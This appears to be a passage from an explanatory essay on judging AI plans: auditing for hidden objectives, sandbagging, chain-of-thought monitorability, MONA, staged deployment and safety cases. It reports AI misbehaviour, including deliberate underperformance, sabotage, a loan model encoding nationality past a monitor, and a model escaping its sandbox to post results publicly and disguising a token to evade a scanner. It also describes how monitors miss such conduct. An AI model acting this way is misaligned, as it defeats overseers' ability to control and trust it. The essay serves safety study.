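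The same task was also difficult for AI auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of runs. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised this to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because its developers had used this task while building it. The interpretability tools and training-data searches were key to its successes, so an outside evaluator who could only chat with the model would probably have done worse.

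An internal signal can be present without being easy to recognise. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that simple attempts to make a copy of the model reveal its objective all failed. They found one feature that was active whenever the model exploited a flaw, but in the original model the same feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text. They are unsure whether an auditor who came across it would have worked out the objective.

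AuditBench gives a broader comparison, using 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool, which used a second model to write many different openings for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did less well. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

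The auditor also often failed to act on useful evidence it had. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing programs that only returned the answers needed to pass the tests. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code and puzzles. This is another example of the comprehensibility problem, in which the evaluator is an AI system.

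The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reached a different result about tools. Its target models deliberately underperformed on tests, and imitated weaker models so closely that their outputs showed almost no sign of it. Methods that read internal activity were more promising, although the team that built the models could trigger false alarms. The best tool therefore seems to depend on what a model is hiding and how it learned to hide it, which an evaluator of a new model doesn't know.

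Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, helped by an AI agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores flagged only one of the saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but lost it when condensing them into one report. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, so the result is weak evidence about models that have.

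All these secrets were planted, which may make them easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model puts its planted bias into words and how often auditors find the bias by prompting. Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave a predictor the transcript of a conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change what the model did. Three interpretability tools that had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour did not improve the predictions beyond what the transcript alone allowed. One of the tools describes internal activity in words. Its descriptions almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the detail that affected it, but they linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6% of cases.

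### Reading what a model writes before it answers

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is mostly in ordinary language, so a monitor can read it without interpretability tools. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warn that monitors will miss some misbehaviour and that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor models this way.

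Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for such monitoring to work:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and needs it for complex reasoning.
2. The text is readable.
3. The text is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour.
5. The monitor does better with the text than with the model's actions alone.

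A hospital scheduler might meet the first condition for one plan but not for another. If it had to write out its check that closing the gaps would worsen none of the board's figures, a monitor could see what it had left out, but it might be able to do the check without writing anything for the monitor to read. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark with a similar pattern, in which monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected a model's final answer than when it shaped the steps leading to it.

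The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). But this test may be too strict. Zaman and Srivastava later showed that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

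Extra text can also make a monitor worse. In a simulated security exercise by the AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model monitored another. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the higher miss rate. The monitor may have accepted a plausible justification for an action it should have questioned. The institute also notes that models from the same family may share blind spots.

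GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the model before it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (September 2026). Google DeepMind has reported a milder problem with Gemini 4 Argon, whose reasoning it still considers legible and informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitoring will become harder as developers build more intelligent models. It reports that better base models can solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. It describes its measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability.

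Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Punishing a model for what it writes is risky, because the model may learn to hide a bad intention while still acting on it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) instead describes a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. The method helped with three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. These results are early, and the largest developers would have to try the method on their own models before anyone could rely on it.

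Outsiders can't easily follow the trend at present. Davies and Bearman looked for one published indicator for each of their five conditions and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported all five. Each indicator had appeared in at least one company's reports, so publishing all five seems feasible.

### Motives and consequences

Most of these audits look for a motive, such as a hidden objective or a wish to sabotage. A plan's harmful consequences are a separate thing to look for, and a system can contain either one without the other. Three hypothetical schedulers could all propose the timetable that causes infections:

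| Scheduler | Is there a harmful intention inside? | Is there a forecast of infections inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the infections so that the board will approve | Yes | Yes |
| Has forecast the infections but gives them no weight | No | Yes |
| Has no data on sterilisation | No | No |

A perfect search for bad motives would expose only the scheduler that hides the infections, while a perfect method for eliciting latent knowledge would also expose the one that has forecast them but gives them no weight. Neither method would find anything in the scheduler with no data, even though its patients would be no safer.

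Real systems also do the wrong thing for harmless reasons. Agent A in the maze had no aim beyond its reward and relied on the floor. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, a model helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review and legal oversight. The investigating model traced this behaviour to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Few people who read that instruction beforehand would have predicted this behaviour.

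Evaluators can still learn something from a search that finds nothing. If an engineer establishes that the scheduler has no variable for sterilisation, the board knows the scheduler's forecasts can't account for infections caused by poor sterilisation. But she would look for that variable only if somebody had thought that sterilisation might matter. Hubinger's standard has a similar limit, since the developers of the simple scheduler could meet it without knowing how the hospital cleans its instruments.

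A clear advantage of searching for motives is that they carry over from plan to plan. If a scheduler wants to mislead the board, every timetable it proposes is suspect. Consequences depend on the plan, so the board would have to search for them again for each new one.

### Evidence that people will act on

The comprehensibility problem also applies to evidence from inside the system, which may not persuade people to withdraw a valuable system if they can't understand it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that internal evidence alone is unlikely to persuade them. Suppose a trained reporter says that an action will have very bad consequences and that this is probably no accident, but people can't see how, even after hearing an explanation. The essay predicts that decision-makers would not respond strongly, even if the method had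 excellent theoretical and experimental support. They would want to see the system do something bad that they could understand for themselves.

Such reluctance needn't be foolish. Suppose 1 in 100 models of some kind is misaligned, and that a detector gives a warning for 90% of the misaligned ones and 5% of the others. After a warning, the chance that the model is misaligned is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%.$$

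A 15% chance could well justify withdrawing a powerful system, but the company that sells it could dispute all three numbers used to calculate that chance. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on models with faults they planted themselves. Doctors can act on blood tests they couldn't explain in detail because others have compared the results with what happened to patients. Nobody has a similar record for dangerous misalignment, and collecting one would mean letting misaligned systems cause harm.

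Internal evidence can lead people to behaviour they can understand. In one of Anthropic's examples, an auditing agent used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water. On one set of AuditBench models, the auditor detected a planted bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to topics to ask about. Anyone could then judge the model's answers without knowing what a sparse autoencoder is. The sparse autoencoder was not essential, though, because two methods that used only prompting each detected the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

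Redwood Research accepts this use of internal evidence but cautions that investigators who search hard enough may be able to make any model look misaligned. It also grants that internal evidence could help people interpret sabotage they had already seen, or trigger a commitment they had made in advance. For example, a hospital and its vendor could agree before an audit that a particular warning would delay the launch by three months. They would still have to be persuaded that the rule was sensible, but neither side would know yet whom it would hurt.

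This reply doesn't help when the bad behaviour would appear only in a situation too dangerous to create, or when people could watch it and still not see what was wrong. It works much better for consequences that somebody can check independently. If a tool reports that used instruments will wait three hours longer, the board can phone the sterilisation room instead of trusting the tool, but it can't check a reported motive that way.

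## Restricting systems to plans that can be judged

Reports, tests, critics and audits are meant to help the hospital board judge whatever timetable the scheduler proposes. The board could instead restrict the scheduler to timetables the board can judge. The simplest way is to list the permitted changes, much as the tokamak team did not let their controller use the risky coils. If the scheduler could reorder operations but not shorten the gaps between them, the cleaning rota would stay as it is and nobody would have to foresee the infections, but waiting times might fall by 5% instead of 12%.

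Such a list works only if its writers know which actions are dangerous. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) add in *MONA* that there are usually many ways to do the same thing in the real world. A scheduler that can't shorten the gaps might move all the long operations to the afternoon, and used instruments would pile up anyway. Some researchers have therefore looked for restrictions that don't require a list of dangerous actions.

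### Approving each step by foresight

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow it. A system can therefore learn a first step whose only benefit is to set up a later one, even if no person understands the connection. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an approval score. To set the score, an evaluator estimates how much the action will help in the long run, without seeing what it leads to. At step $i$ of $T$, the two methods favour the action with the highest value of

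$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{T} r_j\Big] \;\text{ (ordinary)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r^I_i + r^A_i \;\text{ (MONA)},$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval score.

Suppose the hospital's scheduler also decides when patients go home, and earns reward for low infection figures. The hospital counts only infections that appear on the ward, so sending patients home early improves the figures without preventing any infections. The rewards below are invented:

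| What the scheduler does | Reward now, including approval | Reward later, from the figures | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps patients in for the usual time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends them home early, which the board dislikes | −1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Sends them home early, which the board likes because it frees beds | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

If the board dislikes early discharge, ordinary training still favours it because the later reward outweighs the disapproval. MONA removes the reward for exploiting the gap in the hospital's records, so it doesn't favour early discharge, even if nobody notices that the practice distorts the figures. But if the board mistakenly approves of early discharge, MONA favours it too, and the infections still go unrecorded.

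Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a MONA system chooses an action, its training gives it no incentive to control any later state or reward. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of the current action, for example by making the action look better than it is. The theorem covers only incentives, so it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A system could find a multi-step trick by accident, or earlier training could have given it a disposition to use one.

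### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In one of the team's experiments, a language model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The team built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Ignoring nationality therefore limited the score a model could reach.

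With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than that, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for applicants it should reject. One summary gave a Welsh applicant a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while an otherwise identical English applicant had "very little disposable income". When the team swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model, trained on the same rewards, scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

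This demonstrates a hidden chain well, because each summary looks reasonable by itself and the monitor read every word. It is weaker evidence about the approval score. The team once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the model received more reward for mentioning nationality, and the results hardly changed, which suggests that the short horizon caused most of the effect.

The approval must also not depend on the actual outcomes of actions. The team tried scoring each summary by the loan decision that a second, fixed model made after reading it. The first model then learned to signal nationality to the second through the summary's tone. Hindsight simulation also rates actions by outcomes, though simulated ones, so using it to set the approval score would bring back some of the problem that MONA removes.

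### What the restriction costs

A MONA system also fails to learn good plans whose point the evaluator can't see. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's unconventional move against Lee Sedol would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because it surprised human experts. But the system can do more than copy people. If the approval score correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the system will earn at least as much reward as the expert, and with ideal approval its plans would be optimal. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose tricks people could probably still detect and fix.

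Real approval is far from ideal, and a trained model would often have to provide it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in one of the original test environments, a small grid where a system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the system can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original results, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time and to the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

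Heath's best run with approval from a trained model showed no tricks, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. A system that has barely learned the task is unlikely to have learned to cheat at it, so the absence of tricks is weak evidence that trained approval is safe.

MONA also does nothing about harm within a single step. If the scheduler proposes a whole timetable at once, a board that sees only shorter waits will give high approval to closing the gaps. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the evaluator to judge accurately. But the board could still end up with the timetable that causes infections by approving twenty small changes to the gaps, each harmless by itself.

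### Learners that ask

Another restriction is to let a system decide only cases where its training data determine the answer. Taylor and colleagues describe one version, "knows what it knows" learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far. If they all predict the same answer for a new case, the learner gives that answer. If their predictions differ, it asks a person and discards the hypotheses that the reply contradicts.

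In a well-known parable, the US army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The pictures of Soviet tanks all came from a sunny day and those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network learned to distinguish bright pictures from dark ones. A learner that had kept both hypotheses, tank type and brightness, would ask for help with a bright picture of an American tank. Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar problem in his laboratory, where a classifier identified types of bug by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides because his team had prepared the slides on different days.

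If the learner starts with $k$ hypotheses, one of which is correct, and people answer its questions correctly, it will never give a wrong answer. It will also ask at most $k - 1$ questions, because each reply eliminates at least one hypothesis.

Suppose every timetable the hospital board has accepted cut waiting times and also left gaps of at least 15 minutes. The board might want only shorter waits, or it might want the gaps as well. These two hypotheses imply different answers about a timetable without gaps, so the learner abstains and asks the board. The board may then realise that the gaps help prevent infections, even though nobody had mentioned infections before. This makes abstention unusually promising for the explicitness problem, because the question draws attention to whatever is new about a plan.

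The same learner can also be confidently wrong. If all its hypotheses concern waiting times, surgeons' hours and costs, the new timetable may satisfy all of them, and the learner will approve it without asking. The correct rule, which depends on how long instruments wait, was never among the hypotheses.

A wrong reply can also do lasting damage. If the board looks only at waiting times and tells the learner that closing the gaps is fine, the learner discards the hypothesis that gaps matter and has no reason to ask about them again.

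The human effort required depends on how many questions people have to answer. When Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016, efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, such as short lists or linear rules with few variables. A large neural network can represent far more hypotheses, and if the learner kept all those that fit the data, some would disagree about almost every new case. Ideally, a learner would also detect when none of its hypotheses fits. One method does this in some cases, but even for linear rules the number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

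Conformal prediction is a less demanding alternative. It gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, if new cases resemble the old ones in certain ways. Taylor and colleagues think this is not enough where a single error could be very harmful.

### Proving that a plan is safe in a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a still stricter standard, under which a system needs a quantitative guarantee of safety. Three components produce the guarantee:

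- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It may produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Dalrymple and colleagues don't think tests alone are enough for a dangerous system. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the present state of AI with early bridge building. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

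Such a guarantee would help a great deal with the comprehensibility problem. The verifier could check all 40,000 rows of the scheduler's output, so the board would only have to understand the world model and the specification. Both stay largely the same from one timetable to the next, so experts could spend months checking them once instead of spending an afternoon on each plan.

Suppose the hospital's world model covers theatres, surgeons, patients and cleaners, and the specification allows at most 5 serious infections per 10,000 operations. The model leaves out the wait before sterilisation, so the verifier proves that the rate stays at 5 when the gaps close. The certificate is valid but infections still rise, as with the earlier proof that assumed prompt sterilisation.

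Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and to overestimate such effects where feasible. By that definition, the hospital's system isn't guaranteed safe, because its model omits a cause of infection. But the board can't learn this from the certificate, because the verifier checks the timetable against the model without checking that the model matches the hospital.

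Overestimating effects offers more practical protection. Suppose the new timetable changes 20 working practices, and the model allows for up to 1 point of harm from each change because nobody knows what the practices do. The possible harm is 20 points against a benefit of 12, so the verifier would not certify the timetable. It would certify a smaller one that changes four practices for a benefit of 5.

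However, moving the cleaning shift alone lowers a timetable's true value by 30 points in this example. If the smaller timetable includes that change, it has a certificate even though its true value is $5 - 30 = -25$. Allowing 30 points for every practice would prevent this mistake, but then no timetable with a benefit of 12 could change any practice. To set a useful allowance, someone has to find out roughly how much each practice matters.

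Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several world models and specifications, or probability distributions over them. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but three teams who had never visited the hospital's sterilisation room would probably all leave it out of their models.

### Releasing a system in stages

If no restriction on plans is reliable enough, the vendor can restrict how many people a bad plan affects. In staged deployment, a system starts with few users or little access, and its developers look at the results before giving it more. This retrospective evaluation of each stage informs the prospective evaluation of the next.

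A trial of about 1,000 operations would usually detect the version of the timetable that raises serious infections from 1 in 2,000 operations to 1 in 100. A hospital that performs 10,000 operations a year would need about five weeks to run the trial and another six for the infections to show. If it went back to the old timetable while it waited, there would be about 10 extra infections. If it kept the new timetable throughout, there would be about 20. If all 200 hospitals had started together and kept the new timetable, there would be about 4,000. Most people would consider a trial at one hospital a tolerable way to learn this, particularly if the patients had agreed to take part.

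Staging works less well for the timetable that raises infections to only 1 in 1,000, because one hospital would need nearly five years to detect the rise. It can also miss harm that depends on scale. Suppose the 200 hospitals share a sterilisation service that can cope with the new timetable in only 50 of them. Pilots in one hospital and then in ten would look fine. A vendor that added ten hospitals at a time would notice the problem soon after passing 50, but with 11 weeks per stage it would need more than four years to reach all 200.

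OpenAI has used staging for the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture on distances between points. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use exposed behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it was told to post its results only to the messaging service Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub to follow the rules of the benchmark it was working on.

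Another time, when a security scanner stopped the model from using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran. OpenAI acknowledges that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. MONA addresses the same problem in training.

OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but the company had designed the safeguards around the same incidents, so the replay is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds of failure.

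The company closed the GitHub post quickly, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The method was a faster way to train a small language model, and it hurt nobody. If the model had instead published instructions for a weapon, restricting its use to a few employees would not have prevented the harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "instantaneous or irremediable" harm among its criteria for risks that developers should prepare for in advance. Gradual release is least useful against such harms, so someone must judge them before the first stage.

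The first stage can also begin before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from a research environment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from internal use to the public.

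These measures take time and computing power. The added monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

### Putting incomplete evidence together

A safety case combines pieces of evidence that are not enough individually, such as a pilot that revealed no problems, a partial proof and a monitor that catches most problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer states an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

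How much confidence this produces depends on how the claims fit together. If the hospital's argument needs five claims to be true and the board has 2% doubt about each, its total doubt could be as high as 10%. Safeguards that back each other up reduce doubt, but by much less if they tend to fail together, as two people checking the same explanation might. For example, a busy day can both delay the instruments and keep a nurse from checking them.

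OpenAI set out its own version on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes guidelines with three parts:

- Alignment training should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, for instance by cleaning up the training data.
- Containment should keep a model inside its sandbox, which other models repeatedly try to break out of.
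- Monitoring should detect misbehaviour, alert a person and pause the training run automatically. The company also recommends keeping records that a model can't alter.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November the company said it had introduced them.

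The three parts are meant to compensate for one another's failures, but they can fail together. OpenAI's model got past the scanner through the same persistence that got it out of its sandbox. Containment is also incomplete. About three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

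Bloomfield and Rushby favour a safety argument that depends on the machine learning components as little as possible. Engineers would surround these components with simpler guards that they understand. The hospital could install a device that blocks the next operation whenever a tray of instruments has waited an hour. The safety case for late sterilisation would then rest on the device, whatever the scheduler proposed, though some operations would be cancelled. But the device covers only this hazard, and a safety case can look complete when it omits an entire hazard. An outsider, such as a sterilisation manager, can at least search its structure for the missing claim.

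On 30 November, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and the limits could change as safeguards improve. OpenAI wants common standards partly because its own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage.

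Such a limit would address the comprehensibility problem by keeping developers from building systems whose behaviour nobody can follow. It would help much less with the explicitness problem, which arises even with the simple scheduler, a system far less capable than any the limit would cover.
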